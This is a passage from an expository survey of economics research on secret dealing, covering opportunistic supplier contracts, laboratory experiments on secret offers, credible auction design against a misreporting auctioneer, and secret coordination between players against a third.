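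The assumption that listeners care only about their own choice suits customers, investors and employers, who each live with the consequences of their own decisions. It is less suitable for committees and elections, where a voter may have to accept a result that others chose. Private lies to a bare majority are therefore most likely to work where each listener decides alone, or where voters do not consider when their own vote would change the result.

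## Secret deals with one partner at another's expense

The double-dealers so far have used only words, but two parties can also sign a binding contract in private and profit at the expense of a third. Economists have studied this mainly in cases where a supplier sells to competing retailers. *Opportunism in Vertical Contracting* (Do and Miklós-Thal, 2020) traces the first analyses to Hart and Tirole (1990), O'Brien and Shaffer (1992) and *Opportunism in Multilateral Vertical Contracting* (McAfee and Schwartz, 1994). In this literature, a supplier is opportunistic if it raises its joint profit with one retailer by harming another.

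### The supplier's temptation

*Partial Secrecy in Vertical Contracting* (Do and Miklos-Thal, 2023) models a supplier with two retailers, none of which has any costs. If the retailers sell a total quantity Q, the price is 1 − Q. The supplier offers each retailer a contract that fixes a quantity and a payment. A retailer accepts if it expects its revenue to cover the payment, and then sells the whole quantity.

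Total revenue is Q(1 − Q), which is highest when Q is 1/2, where the price is 1/2 and revenue is 1/4. If offers are public, the supplier can obtain all of that revenue by offering each retailer 1/4 of a unit for a payment of 1/8. Each retailer sees the other's contract, correctly expects revenue of 1/8 and accepts.

Suppose retailer 2 has signed on these terms and the supplier then secretly offers retailer 1 a quantity q. The price will be 3/4 − q, so retailer 1's revenue will be q(3/4 − q). This is highest at q = 3/8, where it equals 9/64. Under the original contract it was 8/64, so the supplier and retailer 1 have an extra 1/64 to share. But the price falls to 3/8, so retailer 2 earns only 3/32 on goods for which it paid 1/8, and its loss of 1/32 is twice what the other two gain.

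The supplier has fully complied with its contract with retailer 2 and has broken only its spoken or implied assurance about how much it would sell to retailer 1.

A retailer that foresees this will not pay 1/8. The supplier can only sell quantities that leave no pair with a reason to change its deal, which means that each retailer's quantity must be the best one for that retailer and the supplier, given the other's quantity:

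q₁ = (1 − q₂)/2 and q₂ = (1 − q₁)/2, which gives q₁ = q₂ = 1/3.

The price is then 1/3, each retailer pays 1/9, and the supplier earns 2/9.

| | Retailer 1 sells | Retailer 2 sells | Price | Profit of supplier and retailer 1 | Profit of retailer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public contracts | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Secret deal that retailer 2 does not foresee | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 17/64 | −1/32 | 15/64 |
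| Secret deals that both retailers foresee | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 0 | 2/9 |

Being able to betray a partner in secret therefore reduces the supplier's profit by 1/36, or about 11%. The supplier would be better off if it could commit to making no secret deals, much as the speaker under mutual discipline gains from having to talk in public. Consumers benefit from secrecy because it lowers the price from 1/2 to 1/3, so competition authorities are wary of some of the remedies discussed below.

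### How retailers interpret a surprising offer

The result depends on what a retailer concludes from an unexpected offer. Bayes's rule does not determine that conclusion, because it is undefined after an event with a prior probability of zero.

The calculation above assumes passive beliefs: a retailer that receives a surprising offer still thinks its rival received the expected one. McAfee and Schwartz (1995), in *The non-existence of pairwise-proof equilibrium*, give one justification. The retailer may take the surprise for a mistake unrelated to the rival's contract, which makes sense if, for example, the supplier uses a different agent for each retailer.

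A retailer with symmetric beliefs instead assumes that its rival received the same surprising offer. It will pay at most q(1 − 2q) for a quantity q, which is never more than 1/8. The supplier then gains nothing by offering a quantity above 1/4, and it earns the full profit of 1/4 despite the secrecy.

A retailer with wary beliefs assumes that its rival received whichever offer suits the supplier best, given the retailer's own offer. In this example, that is the same offer it would assume under passive beliefs. Retailer 2 cannot see retailer 1's contract and will pay the same whatever it contains, so the supplier has no reason to change one offer when it changes the other.

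The two assumptions lead to different predictions when retailers compete on price and pay the supplier for each unit they order. If the supplier gives retailer 1 a discount, retailer 1 cuts its price and takes customers from retailer 2, which then orders less from the supplier. The supplier may therefore want to change retailer 2's terms too, and retailer 1 should expect this. Rey and Vergé (2004), in *Bilateral Control with Vertical Contracts*, argue that passive beliefs are less plausible than wary ones in many such situations and may leave the model without an equilibrium. They find that equilibria with wary beliefs exist in a broad range of cases, and that the supplier still behaves opportunistically.

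Retailers may also differ in their beliefs. Martin, Normann and Snyder (2001), in *Vertical foreclosure in experimental markets*, consider a population in which a share s of retailers have symmetric beliefs and the rest have passive ones. In the example, only the passive retailers would accept the secret offer of 3/8 for 9/64, so the supplier could expect to collect (1 − s) × 9/64. This is no more than the 1/8 from the honest contract if s is at least 1/9, so one retailer in nine with symmetric beliefs can be enough to deter the secret offer. However, this is only the best equilibrium for the supplier, and the players may settle on a worse one.

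### Why there may be no equilibrium

In an equilibrium with passive beliefs, the supplier and a retailer can't gain by changing only their own deal. But the supplier can also change both deals at once, with each retailer believing that it alone has received a new offer. The supplier must not be able to profit from this either, and sometimes no deals meet both conditions, so no such equilibrium exists.

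In their 1995 article, McAfee and Schwartz show this for contracts with a fixed fee and a price per unit. The retailers sign in private, learn each other's terms, and then decide how much to buy and sell. Suppose the retail price is still 1 − Q but each unit now costs the supplier 0.6. If the supplier gives retailer 1 a lower unit price, retailer 2 sells less once it sees that its rival pays less per unit. Retailer 1 earns more as a result, and the supplier can collect this gain in advance through a higher fixed fee.

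Each pair has this incentive until the unit price falls to 0.4, which is below cost. At that point, each retailer sells 0.2 and the retail price is 0.6. The supplier loses 0.08 on the goods and recovers 0.08 in fees, so its profit is zero. It would do better to offer both retailers a unit price of 0.8 with no fee. Both would accept, since they would owe nothing if they bought nothing, and the supplier would earn about 0.027. But those terms are not stable either, because each pair would again gain from a lower unit price and a higher fee. With three or more retailers, the terms that no pair wants to change would leave the supplier with a loss.

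O'Brien and Shaffer's analysis considered only changes to one deal at a time, and Rey and Vergé caution that this approach can overlook the lack of an equilibrium. An equilibrium does exist in the quantity example, where the contracts fix what each retailer will sell, and in McAfee and Schwartz's model if the retailers never learn each other's terms. In that case, the supplier charges every retailer exactly what a unit costs to produce.

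### Contractual remedies

A nondiscrimination clause entitles a retailer to any terms that the supplier gives its rival. McAfee and Schwartz found in 1994 that such clauses generally cannot prevent opportunism through secret deals, even when the retailers are identical.

A clause that lets a retailer switch to its rival's contract can fail to protect it. In the example, suppose that retailer 2 discovers the secret deal and may exchange its contract for retailer 1's, which is 3/8 of a unit for 9/64. If it switches, both retailers sell 3/8, the price falls to 1/4 and retailer 2 loses 3/64. If it keeps its old contract, it loses only 2/64. The right to switch is worthless here because retailer 1's terms were valuable only while one retailer had them. Martin and colleagues cite later work by DeGraba (1996) as showing that such clauses are sometimes sufficient.

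Requiring the supplier to give both retailers the same quantity would work better in this example. The supplier would then earn 2q(1 − 2q), which is highest at the honest quantity of 1/4. But uniform terms cannot be adapted to retailers with different needs. McAfee and Schwartz suggest that suppliers accept such crude commitments anyway to reassure their customers, which could explain why franchise contracts are so uniform and change so little over time.

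They offer the same explanation for exclusive contracts. A supplier with an exclusive retailer can sell it 1/2 of a unit for 1/4, the whole monopoly profit. But exclusivity makes cheating more tempting. The supplier could collect another 1/16 by secretly selling 1/4 of a unit to the other retailer. That is four times the gain from the earlier secret deal, and the exclusive retailer would lose 1/8. The promise of exclusivity is useful only if the retailer can detect a violation and enforce the contract.

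Under resale price maintenance, the supplier controls the price that retailers charge. O'Brien and Shaffer concluded that this prevents opportunism, and Rey and Vergé confirmed the result with a more standard equilibrium concept. In the example with no costs, the supplier could set the retail price at 1/2 and charge the retailers 1/2 per unit, with no upfront fee. The retailers would earn nothing on each sale, so a secret deal with one could not take profit from the other. If the supplier let retailer 1 undercut its rival at 0.49, retailer 1 would win every customer, but its joint profit with the supplier would fall from 0.25 to 0.2499.

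A merger with one retailer also removes the temptation. The merged firm can sell 1/2 through its own shop, and any sale to the other retailer would reduce its own revenue.

### Disclosure, leaks and renegotiation

Contracts are rarely fully public or fully secret. In *Partial Secrecy*, Do and Miklos-Thal suppose that the quantities a supplier offers contain small random errors and that each retailer receives an imprecise signal of its rival's quantity. The retailer estimates that quantity by taking a weighted average of what it expected, with weight w, and what the signal indicates. The weight w is 0 when contracts are public and 1 when they are secret.

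If the supplier now offers retailer 1 more, retailer 2 learns part of the truth and pays less. At the supplier's best choice of q₁,

1 − 2q₁ − q₂ − (1 − w)q₂ = 0.

The first three terms are the effect on what retailer 1 will pay, and the last is the effect on retailer 2's payment. Since both retailers sell the same quantity in equilibrium, each sells 1/(4 − w). This is 1/4 with public contracts and 1/3 with secret ones, as before. When w is one half, each sells 2/7 and total profit is about 0.245, if the random errors are small enough to ignore. Secrecy then reduces the supplier's profit by 0.005, compared with 0.028 when secrecy is complete, so even an unreliable leak can prevent much of the loss.

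But the leak has to be credible. Retailers give more weight to their expectations when they think the supplier's offers rarely vary and the signal is noisy. If the errors become very small compared with the noise, this weight, w, approaches 1, and retailers treat any sign of a secret deal as a false alarm and behave as if they had passive beliefs.

Even full disclosure may not help if the supplier can renegotiate. In *Opportunism in Vertical Contracting*, Do and Miklós-Thal model a supplier that renegotiates with each retailer at random times. A new deal with retailer 1 can harm retailer 2, but the supplier loses nothing from that harm until it next renegotiates with retailer 2, which will then insist on paying less. The supplier is therefore less opportunistic if it is patient or if renegotiations are frequent. When both retailers renegotiate equally often, some opportunism remains no matter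 how patient the supplier is.

Secrecy has different effects when contracts contain only a unit price and no fixed payment. *Vertical Relations, Opportunism, and Welfare* (Gaudin, 2019) finds that secrecy then worsens market distortions only if the retailers' decisions are strategic complements, as when each retailer wants to raise its price if the other does. This holds under both passive and wary beliefs.

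### Secret and public offers in the laboratory

Martin and colleagues tested the theory with 99 economics students in Berlin. In the main comparison, one student acted as a supplier to two retailers, and the groups changed every round. Together, the three players could earn 100 points if the retailers sold two units in total, but only 72 if they sold four. The theory predicted that they would sell two units when offers were public and, assuming passive beliefs, four when offers were secret.

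Moellers, Normann and Snyder (*Communication in vertical markets*, 2017) later repeated the version with secret offers and added a chat stage. With 285 participants, they compared no chat, private chat between the supplier and each retailer, open chat among all three, and a choice between private and open chat. The table shows averages per round, including rounds when a retailer rejected its offer.

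| Experiment | Condition | Units offered | Total profit | Supplier's profit | Retailers' joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and colleagues | Public offers | 2.31 | 86.0 | 56.6 | 29.4 |
| | Secret offers | 3.44 | 69.9 | 53.0 | 16.9 |
| | Secret offers, same partners throughout | 2.91 | 75.4 | 47.9 | 27.5 |
| Moellers and colleagues | Secret offers, no chat | 3.68 | 68.3 | 45.3 | 23.0 |
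| | Secret offers, private chat | 2.98 | 82.5 | 51.1 | 31.4 |
| | Secret offers, choice of chat | 2.55 | 87.4 | 46.2 | 41.2 |
| | Secret offers, open chat | 2.41 | 89.5 | 42.5 | 47.1 |

In Martin and colleagues' experiment, secrecy increased the quantity offered and reduced total profit, as predicted. The retailers bore most of the loss. The supplier earned only 3.6 points less than with public offers, a difference that was not statistically significant. In theory, the supplier takes all the profit and so bears the whole loss from its own secret deals. But retailers often rejected offers that left them too little, so suppliers had to share the extra profit from public offers. A supplier that had merged with one retailer earned much more, at 90.4 points. Keeping the same partners for all ten rounds made no significant difference.

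No single assumption fit the students' beliefs. Some retailers in the random groups received secret offers of one unit for between 30 and 50 points. A retailer with passive beliefs should reject such an offer, because it expects its rival to sell two units, which would leave it with revenue of only 30. A retailer with symmetric beliefs should accept, because it expects revenue of at least 50. In the last five rounds, retailers accepted two thirds of the 27 such offers. Their trust was often misplaced, since only 37% of the rivals had received an identical offer.

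Private chat reduced the quantity suppliers offered from 3.68 to 2.98 units, even though it could have helped them arrange secret favours and nothing said in it was binding. Moellers and colleagues asked two people to read a sample of the chats and guess the offers that followed. Over 80% of their guesses about quantities in private chats were correct, so most suppliers evidently kept their word. Suppliers who later offered the profitable total of two units often used the German plural "you" when writing to a single retailer, which suggests they were describing a deal for both retailers.

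Some suppliers used private chats to propose exclusive deals to both retailers at once. In chats before they offered each retailer two units, suppliers more often used words such as "we", "50:50" and "nothing", apparently proposing to split the profits with one retailer and leave the other out.

When players could chat both openly and privately, they used the open channel in 95% of rounds and a private one in 58%. Rounds with private messages had 0.59 more units on offer, and the supplier's share of the profit was 16 percentage points higher. This is a correlation, so the private messages may not have caused these differences. Retailers were more likely than suppliers to start private conversations, even though retailers as a group did worse in rounds that had them.

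## A go-between who misreports the participants to one another

The supplier in the previous models spoke for itself, but a double-dealer may also carry messages between people who never talk to each other, and misreport each of them to the rest. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, describe a middleman between one seller and one buyer. The seller names a price, the middleman passes it on, and if the buyer accepts, the middleman keeps a 10% commission. If the seller asks for 100, an honest middleman earns 10. A dishonest one can tell the buyer the price is 120, hand the seller 90 and keep 30. The buyer thinks the seller asked for 120, the seller thinks the buyer paid 100, and neither has seen anything that contradicts this.

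### Safe deviations and credible mechanisms

Akbarpour and Li mainly study an auctioneer who sells one item and talks to each bidder separately, as if by telephone. Before calling anyone, she announces a mechanism, a set of rules for whom she will call, what she will tell them, which replies they may give, and how the replies determine the winner and the payments. Each bidder hears only their own calls, and at the end learns only whether they won and what they owe.

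The auctioneer may depart from the rules, but only through a safe deviation, which no single bidder can detect. The test for one works as follows:

1. Take one bidder and list everything that bidder observes: the messages, the replies, and their own part of the outcome.
2. Look for an innocent explanation, meaning some set of values for the other bidders that would have led to exactly the same observation under the announced rules.
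3. Repeat this for every bidder and for every combination of values the bidders might really have. The deviation is safe if an innocent explanation always exists.

In symbols, let θᵢ be bidder i's private value, θ₋ᵢ the others' real values and oᵢ what bidder i observes. A deviation is safe if, for every i and all real values, there are some invented values θ̂₋ᵢ such that

oᵢ(deviation, θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) = oᵢ(rules, θᵢ, θ̂₋ᵢ).

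The auctioneer can report different invented values to different bidders, even contradictory ones, as long as each bidder finds what they hear plausible.

A mechanism is credible if no safe deviation gives the auctioneer a higher expected payoff than following the rules, when the bidders behave as the rules intend. Even a dishonest auctioneer then has no incentive to cheat in ways nobody would notice.

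### The lie in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose B values the item at 10 and C values it at 6. B can do no better than bid 10, because B's bid affects whether B wins but not the price B pays. With a lower bid, B might miss a chance to buy the item for less than 10, and with a higher one, B might pay more than 10. An auction is strategy-proof if honest bidding is best whatever the others do.

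If B bids 10 and C bids 6, B should pay 6. The auctioneer can instead tell B that C bid 9.9 and charge B that amount. B has an innocent explanation, which is that C valued the item at 9.9. C loses and pays nothing, as the rules require. The deviation is therefore safe, and it earns the auctioneer another 3.9.

The auctioneer gains only if the bidders trust her. Suppose there are two bidders, each equally likely to value the item at any amount from 0 to 10. If both bid their true value, the lower bid averages 3.33 and the higher one 6.67, so an auctioneer who charges just under the winning bid earns about twice as much as an honest one, who charges the lower bid. But if the bidders expect to pay roughly what they bid, they will bid half their value, and her average income will fall to 3.33. She then earns no more than an honest auctioneer, and the bidders can no longer rely on the simple rule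 of bidding what the item is worth to them.

Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging an elderly customer his full mail bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. They also cite an industry newsletter's claim that online advertising auctioneers raised their minimum prices after seeing the bids. According to the newsletter, ad buyers and publishers could identify the culprit only by comparing their data.

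### Why a first-price auction removes the lie

In a first-price auction, everyone submits one sealed bid and the highest bidder pays their own bid. B knows the price of winning before the auctioneer says anything, so she cannot raise it by lying about C. She would earn less by selling to C, and nothing by claiming that someone outbid them both. The drawback is that bidders have to guess how far below their true value to bid. In the example above, with values from 0 to 10, B would bid 5 and C would bid 3.

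This protection works only if B can refuse to pay more than the bid. *Very Credible Auction* (Sornwanee, 2026) considers a seller who takes the bids and then makes one bidder a final offer at any price. B's bid of 5 reveals that the item is worth 10 to B, so the seller can ask for nearly 10, perhaps under another name, and B will still accept. A first-price auction is therefore credible only if the sale ends with the bids.

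### Why an ascending auction makes the lie risky

In an ascending auction, the auctioneer raises the price step by step and asks each bidder to stay in or quit. The last bidder left pays the current price. This is strategy-proof because a bidder only needs to stay in until the price reaches their value. The auctioneer can still invent a rival over the telephone, but she has to do it before she knows how much the remaining bidder would pay.

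Suppose the auction starts at a reserve (minimum) price of 5, and C quits at 6. The auctioneer knows only that B's value lies between 6 and 10. If she stops now, she gets 6. If she pretends that C is still bidding and pushes the price to 7, B stays with probability 3/4, so she gets 5.25 on average. Pushing it to 9.9 yields only about 0.25 on average. B's value is actually 10, so the lie would have worked, but she can't know this when she decides.

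Without a reserve, the auctioneer would gain by inventing bids until the price reached 5, which is the most profitable reserve for these values. If C quit at 3, for example, B's value could be anything from 3 to 10. Selling at once would earn 3, while inventing bids up to 5 would earn 5 × 5/7, or about 3.57, on average. Akbarpour and Li conclude that an ascending auction is credible because it is optimal, meaning that it earns the highest expected revenue possible when bidders behave strategically and can decline to take part. If the auctioneer could gain from some safe deviation, she could announce it as a new set of rules without changing how anyone bids, and the original auction would not have been optimal.

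### The trilemma

In a static auction, each bidder replies once, without any information about the other bids. Akbarpour and Li show that an optimal auction can be any two of static, strategy-proof and credible, but not all three.

| Auction | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

They prove this for bidders whose private values are independent and come from the same distribution. The distribution must also be "regular", a technical condition that makes it optimal to sell to the highest bidder above a reserve price. Only the winner pays, the auctioneer cares only about revenue, and all communication is private. Under some further technical conditions, these three formats are the only ones with their combinations of properties.

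A seller can avoid this problem by giving up optimality. If she announces a fixed price and picks at random among the willing buyers, she needs only one reply from each, they have no reason to lie, and she cannot gain by lying herself. With two bidders and values from 0 to 10, the best fixed price is about 5.8 and earns 3.85 on average, compared with 4.17 in an optimal auction.

Every credible auction also has what Akbarpour and Li call a pay-as-bid property, meaning that a bidder who might win without hearing from the auctioneer again must already know what they will pay. Otherwise, the auctioneer could charge the highest price the bidder would find plausible.

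A strategy-proof auction can keep the auctioneer from safely misreporting bids only if the losers give up some privacy. Nakamura and Okamoto (2026), in *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility*, consider three bidders with values of 100, 10 and 1, where the winner should pay 10. If the auctioneer asks about high values first and works down, she never learns how low the third value is. But she learns the winner's value before she learns the price, so she can claim that a rival also had 100 and charge the full amount. If she works up instead, she cannot safely do this, but the third bidder accepts a price of 1 and refuses 2, revealing a value that doesn't affect the result. With at least three bidders and three possible values, no fixed sequence of private questions can at once implement the second-price rule, hide the differences among values below the price, and remove every safe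 deviation that sometimes raises revenue and never lowers it.

### A seller with a secret cost

The result for first-price auctions assumes that bidders know the right reserve. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, drop this assumption by giving the seller a private cost, such as what a house is worth to its current owner. A seller with a higher cost should set a higher reserve, so she can lie about her cost as well as about the other bidders.

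In their example, B and C each value the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7. With a cost of 0, she should set a reserve of 1, and a bidder with the higher value then bids 5/3. With a cost of 0.7, she should set a reserve of 2, and only a bidder with the higher value bids. Suppose the cost is 0 and B has already bid 5/3. If the seller is honest with C, she earns 5/3, or 1.67, whatever C does. If she tells C that the reserve is 2, C bids 2 half of the time. The rest of the time C declines and she still has B's bid. Her expected income is

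½ × 2 + ½ × 5/3 = 1.83.

Each bidder hears a reserve that an honest seller might have set, so neither suspects anything. But a bidder who foresees the trick will bid less from the start, and the seller ends up worse off because she cannot commit to honesty.

Banchio and colleagues prove that when costs and values vary continuously, the seller in an optimal first-price auction almost always has a profitable safe deviation. She raises the reserve for the last bidder if earlier bids exceed it and lowers it if they all fall short, in which case the last bidder bids as though the earlier ones were still competing. No other static mechanism is both optimal and credible. The seller can still run a credible static auction if all bidders face the same permitted bids whatever her cost and if she keeps the item when the best bid is below that cost, but this earns her less.

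The optimal ascending auction remains credible. Once B has accepted a price, the seller does best by asking C to beat it and letting the two compete, because she can always go back to B. Not every step-by-step procedure is credible. In a descending auction, where the price falls until someone accepts, the seller may still gain by quoting the last bidder a lower reserve.

A public announcement can replace these extra rounds. If the seller announces the reserve to everyone, she can't quote B and C different ones. Having all bids arrive together at a public deadline also works, because she then has no bid to exploit when she quotes the reserves. But neither bidder can be sure that she has not already spoken privately to the other. In the same example, a seller with a cost of 0 could secretly offer B this deal: B bids 1.48, she publicly announces a reserve of 2, and B gets the item if C does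 not meet it. As with the secret supply contracts, two parties can gain at the expense of a third. If B's value is 2, B's expected gain rises from 0.25 to 0.26 and the seller's from 1.67 to 1.74, while C faces an inflated price.

### Sealed commitments and fines

Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, get around the trilemma by using cryptographic commitments and adding one round. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, in that recipients cannot read the bid inside and the sender cannot change it. In the first round, bidders send their commitments to the auctioneer, who forwards them to everyone. In the second, bidders open their commitments, and she forwards the opened bids. She must therefore commit to any invented bids before she sees the real ones.

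The envelopes alone do not stop the auctioneer from cheating. Real bidders may lose their connection between rounds, so the auction has to continue without any bids that remain sealed, and the auctioneer can exploit this. Suppose the only real buyer values the item at 1 or 2, with equal chances, and the reserve is 1. The auctioneer invents a second buyer who commits to 2. If the real bid is 2, she opens the false bid and charges 2. If the real bid is 1, she leaves the false bid sealed and charges 1. She earns 1.5 on average, while an honest auctioneer would earn 1.

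Ferreira and Weinberg address this by fining anyone who fails to open a commitment and paying the fine to the winner. With a fine of 1, the auctioneer makes nothing when she conceals the false bid, so her average income falls back to 1 and she gains nothing from the trick.

Whether a fine can deter the auctioneer from cheating depends on how likely very high values are. If values have a known maximum, a fine just above it removes any reason to conceal a bid. Without a maximum, the auctioneer might risk a false bid in the hope that a buyer has an exceptionally high value. If the probability of high values falls steadily, roughly as fast as in an exponential distribution or faster, a fine equal to the best reserve price is enough for any number of bidders. With heavier tails, where extreme values are more common, larger fines can limit her gain from cheating to a small fraction of revenue but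 may not eliminate it. No fine works for some distributions with the heaviest tails that still count as regular.

The auctioneer in this scheme still relays every envelope, and Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni (2024), in *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast*, show how she can exploit that. She forwards C's messages to B but not B's messages to C, and asks B to open first. Once she knows B's bid, she uses it to choose a bid for an invented buyer, D, and sends D's commitment to C. B believes that only B and C are taking part, while C believes that the only rival is D. If bidders instead post their commitments where everyone sees them at once, such as on a public blockchain, the auctioneer can still add false bids, but she cannot withhold real ones or see what they contain before committing to her own.

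| How common extreme values are (no upper limit) | Auctioneer relays commitments | Bidders post commitments publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential tails or thinner | credible | credible |
| Heavier tails, such as many Pareto distributions | nearly credible | credible |
| Heaviest regular tails | can fail with any fine | can fail with any fine |

These results assume that the auctioneer cannot break the encryption or turn someone else's commitment into a related one of her own. Chitra and colleagues also describe an ascending version of the scheme that works for all distributions. It usually ends after a few rounds, but the number of rounds has no upper limit.

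### What changes when participants compare notes

A safe deviation only has to fool each participant separately. If B and C talk after the second-price auction, B learns that C bid 6 and can no longer explain the supposed bid of 9.9. Akbarpour and Li extend their definition to groups whose members share what they saw, and require a single innocent explanation to fit everything the group knows. More sharing can only reduce the auctioneer's opportunities to cheat.

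Partial sharing may still achieve little. Suppose a third bidder, D, bid 4 and talks to nobody. B and C can now establish that C did not bid 9.9, but the auctioneer can attribute that bid to D. Akbarpour and Li point out that a second-price auction is not credible if even one bidder keeps their bid to themselves. Direct talk among participants can sometimes replace a go-between. Signed bids would stop the auctioneer from attributing a false bid to a real person, but she could still invent a bidder and sign for it, so the participants also need to know who really took part. In US and Canadian spectrum auctions, the authorities publish all bids and bidders' names afterwards, which Banchio and colleagues say makes even complex payment rules verifiable.

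Participants often have good reasons not to share information with one another. A telephone company may not want its rivals to learn what a radio licence is worth to it, and organisers of procurement auctions often forbid bidders to confer because they might collude. The private channels that prevent collusion also protect a dishonest auctioneer. Appointing a neutral go-between is also difficult, because auction houses usually earn a share of the sale price to motivate them to get a good price.

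### From auctioneers to other go-betweens

Akbarpour and Li note that the go-between in their model need not be an auctioneer. Their definitions also fit an authority that allocates school places, or the National Resident Matching Program, which assigns doctors to American hospitals. In each case, the false reports a go-between could make without being caught depend on what each participant sees, and especially on who sees the final terms. The middleman in the first example could quote 120 because the money passed through his hands. If the buyer had paid the seller directly, both would have seen the same price, which would have exposed the lie.

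Parties can see the final terms of a deal without discovering that a go-between lied to them during the negotiation. Suppose a mediator who favours one side in a peace negotiation falsely tells the other that its opponent has rejected a compromise. Both sides later sign the same treaty, but neither learns that better terms were available. Asking each side to approve the exact terms protects it from obligations it did not accept, much as a first-price auction never charges bidders more than they bid. However, either side may still accept a worse deal than the other would have offered.

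The first-price remedy also relies on the auctioneer wanting only money, and so preferring to sell to the highest bidder. A school official who wants to favour a particular child has no such reason to follow the rules. Auction rules are also unusually precise, which helps bidders recognise an outcome that the rules could not have produced. Sornwanee is concerned with digital platforms whose users may not know how the company will use their answers, or even that they are taking part in an auction. If nobody has announced any rules, participants have nothing to check the go-between's reports against.

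## Two players coordinating in secret against a third

The suppliers and auctioneers in the previous sections used private channels to mislead the people they dealt with. Two players can also use a private channel just to coordinate their actions, which may cause a third player to lose even if neither has told that player anything.

### What a secret coin flip is worth

Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 each choose heads or tails at the same time. Players 1 and 2 win if they choose the same side and player 3 chooses the other. Otherwise player 3 wins. Player 3 knows how often each of the others chooses heads and can respond to it.

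If 1 and 2 cannot communicate, their choices are independent. Let p be the probability that player 1 chooses heads and r the probability that player 2 does. The pair wins with probability pr if player 3 chooses tails, and with probability (1 − p)(1 − r) if player 3 chooses heads. Player 3 picks whichever side makes this probability smaller. The product of the two probabilities is

pr × (1 − p)(1 − r) = p(1 − p) × r(1 − r) ≤ ¼ × ¼ = 1/16,

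because x(1 − x) is never more than ¼. If both probabilities were above ¼, their product would be above 1/16. The smaller one is therefore at most ¼, and the pair can reach that figure if each of them tosses a coin.

Now suppose players 1 and 2 secretly share a coin flip and both choose the side it shows. Their choices always match, and player 3 can only guess which side they chose, so they win half the time. They cannot do better, because player 3 can limit their chance of winning to one half by tossing its own coin.

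A coin flip does not help the pair if player 3 always overhears the result. If the pair follows the flip, player 3 chooses the same side and the pair never wins. If the pair uses it in some other way, players 1 and 2 still choose independently given the result, so the earlier proof applies whichever way the coin lands, and the limit is still ¼. A channel that leaks only occasionally can still help. If player 3 overhears with probability e and the pair never knows when, the pair wins (1 − e)/2 of the time by following the flip, which is more than ¼ when e is below ½.

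The pair's best independent play is a team-maxmin equilibrium, which von Stengel and Koller study in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997). Team members all receive the same payoff and choose independent strategies to maximize it against an opponent who responds in the most damaging way. Basilico, Celli and colleagues note in *Team-Maxmin Equilibrium* (2017) that such an equilibrium always exists and is unique except in degenerate cases. They suggest using it in security problems, where one defender may control several resources that cannot communicate with each other.

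Farina (2021), in the lecture notes *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, contrasts this with two kinds of private contact, in which partners either talk throughout the game or only agree on tactics beforehand. In the coin game, a prior agreement is enough. The partners could even base their "flip" on a clock visible to everyone, as long as player 3 does not know their rule for turning the time into heads or tails. But in poker, colluders would also want to tell each other their cards.

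Farina also shows that the ¼ limit depends on player 3 being able to anticipate the pair. If player 3 had to reveal its probabilities first, players 1 and 2 could both choose the side it was less likely to choose, and would win at least half the time without sharing a secret. In a two-player game with opposed interests, it makes no difference who reveals their probabilities first.

### Creating a secret during play

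In the repeated coin game, players 1 and 2 gain nothing by using their earlier choices as a shared coin flip if everyone sees and remembers every choice. Bavly and Peretz (2019) explain why in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*. Player 3 knows the same history as the pair, and given that history, the next choices of 1 and 2 are independent, so player 3 can still hold them to ¼.

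The pair can do better if player 3 sees less than they do. Suppose 1 and 2 see each other's choices immediately, but player 3 learns the choices and results one round late. In round 1, each partner tosses a coin, and they win a quarter of the time. In round 2, both repeat player 1's first choice, which player 3 has not yet seen, and win half the time. By round 3, player 3 knows that choice, and the partners have no new secret because they only repeated the old one in round 2, so they have to toss coins again. Alternating this way, they win 3/8 of the time on average.

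This alternation may not be the best plan, since the partners could also coordinate partially while generating some new randomness. *Secret Correlation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Gossner and Tomala, 2007) characterises the best trade-off between winning the current round and generating signals for later coordination. *Informationally optimal correlation* (Gossner, Laraki and Tomala, 2009) fully solves a problem of this kind for partners with two actions each.

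Limited memory can have a similar effect. Bavly and Peretz suppose that players 1 and 2 remember the last k rounds and player 3 remembers the last m. If m is less than 2k, the pair can play a long, repeating sequence that looks like secret coin flips to anyone who sees only the last m rounds. Player 3 can therefore have a longer memory than either partner and still be unable to predict them.

However, player 3 also remembers its own choices, and can use them to record what the pair did earlier. Bavly and Peretz prove that when memories are long, the pair's advantage over independent play is at most proportional to √(k/m). Quadrupling player 3's memory thus halves the limit on the pair's gain, and if player 3's memory is far longer than theirs, they can gain almost nothing. *Online Concealed Correlation and Bounded Rationality* (Neyman and Bavly, 2014) shows that in games with more players,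 those capable of complex strategies can coordinate the actions of weaker ones and conceal this from an opponent of intermediate ability.

### Plots that the plotters would break

The partners in the coin game win or lose together, so neither has a reason to betray the other, but most plotters have partly different interests. An ordinary Nash equilibrium does not rule out plots, because it only requires that no player gains by deviating alone. A strong Nash equilibrium requires that no group of any size can change its strategies together so that every member gains. Few games have one, and critics consider the requirement too strict because it effectively assumes unlimited private communication.

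The strong Nash requirement also rules out plans because of plots that would never succeed. Suppose all three players have agreed on a plan, and players 1 and 2 consider secretly abandoning it. If both go ahead, each gains 1 at player 3's expense. But if one of them only pretends to join the plot and warns player 3, the informer gains 2 and the other plotter loses 1. Each would rather inform than go ahead, so the plot would collapse. The original plan is still not a strong Nash equilibrium, because players 1 and 2 could both gain by abandoning it together, even though their plot hardly threatens it.

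A coalition-proof equilibrium only has to withstand plots that are safe from further betrayal. Nothing binds the plotters except their own interests, so if one of them would break the plot, the others have no reason to abandon the plan for it. The plan in the example is coalition-proof, but it would not be if the reward for informing were only 0.5, because each plotter would then prefer to go ahead when the other did.

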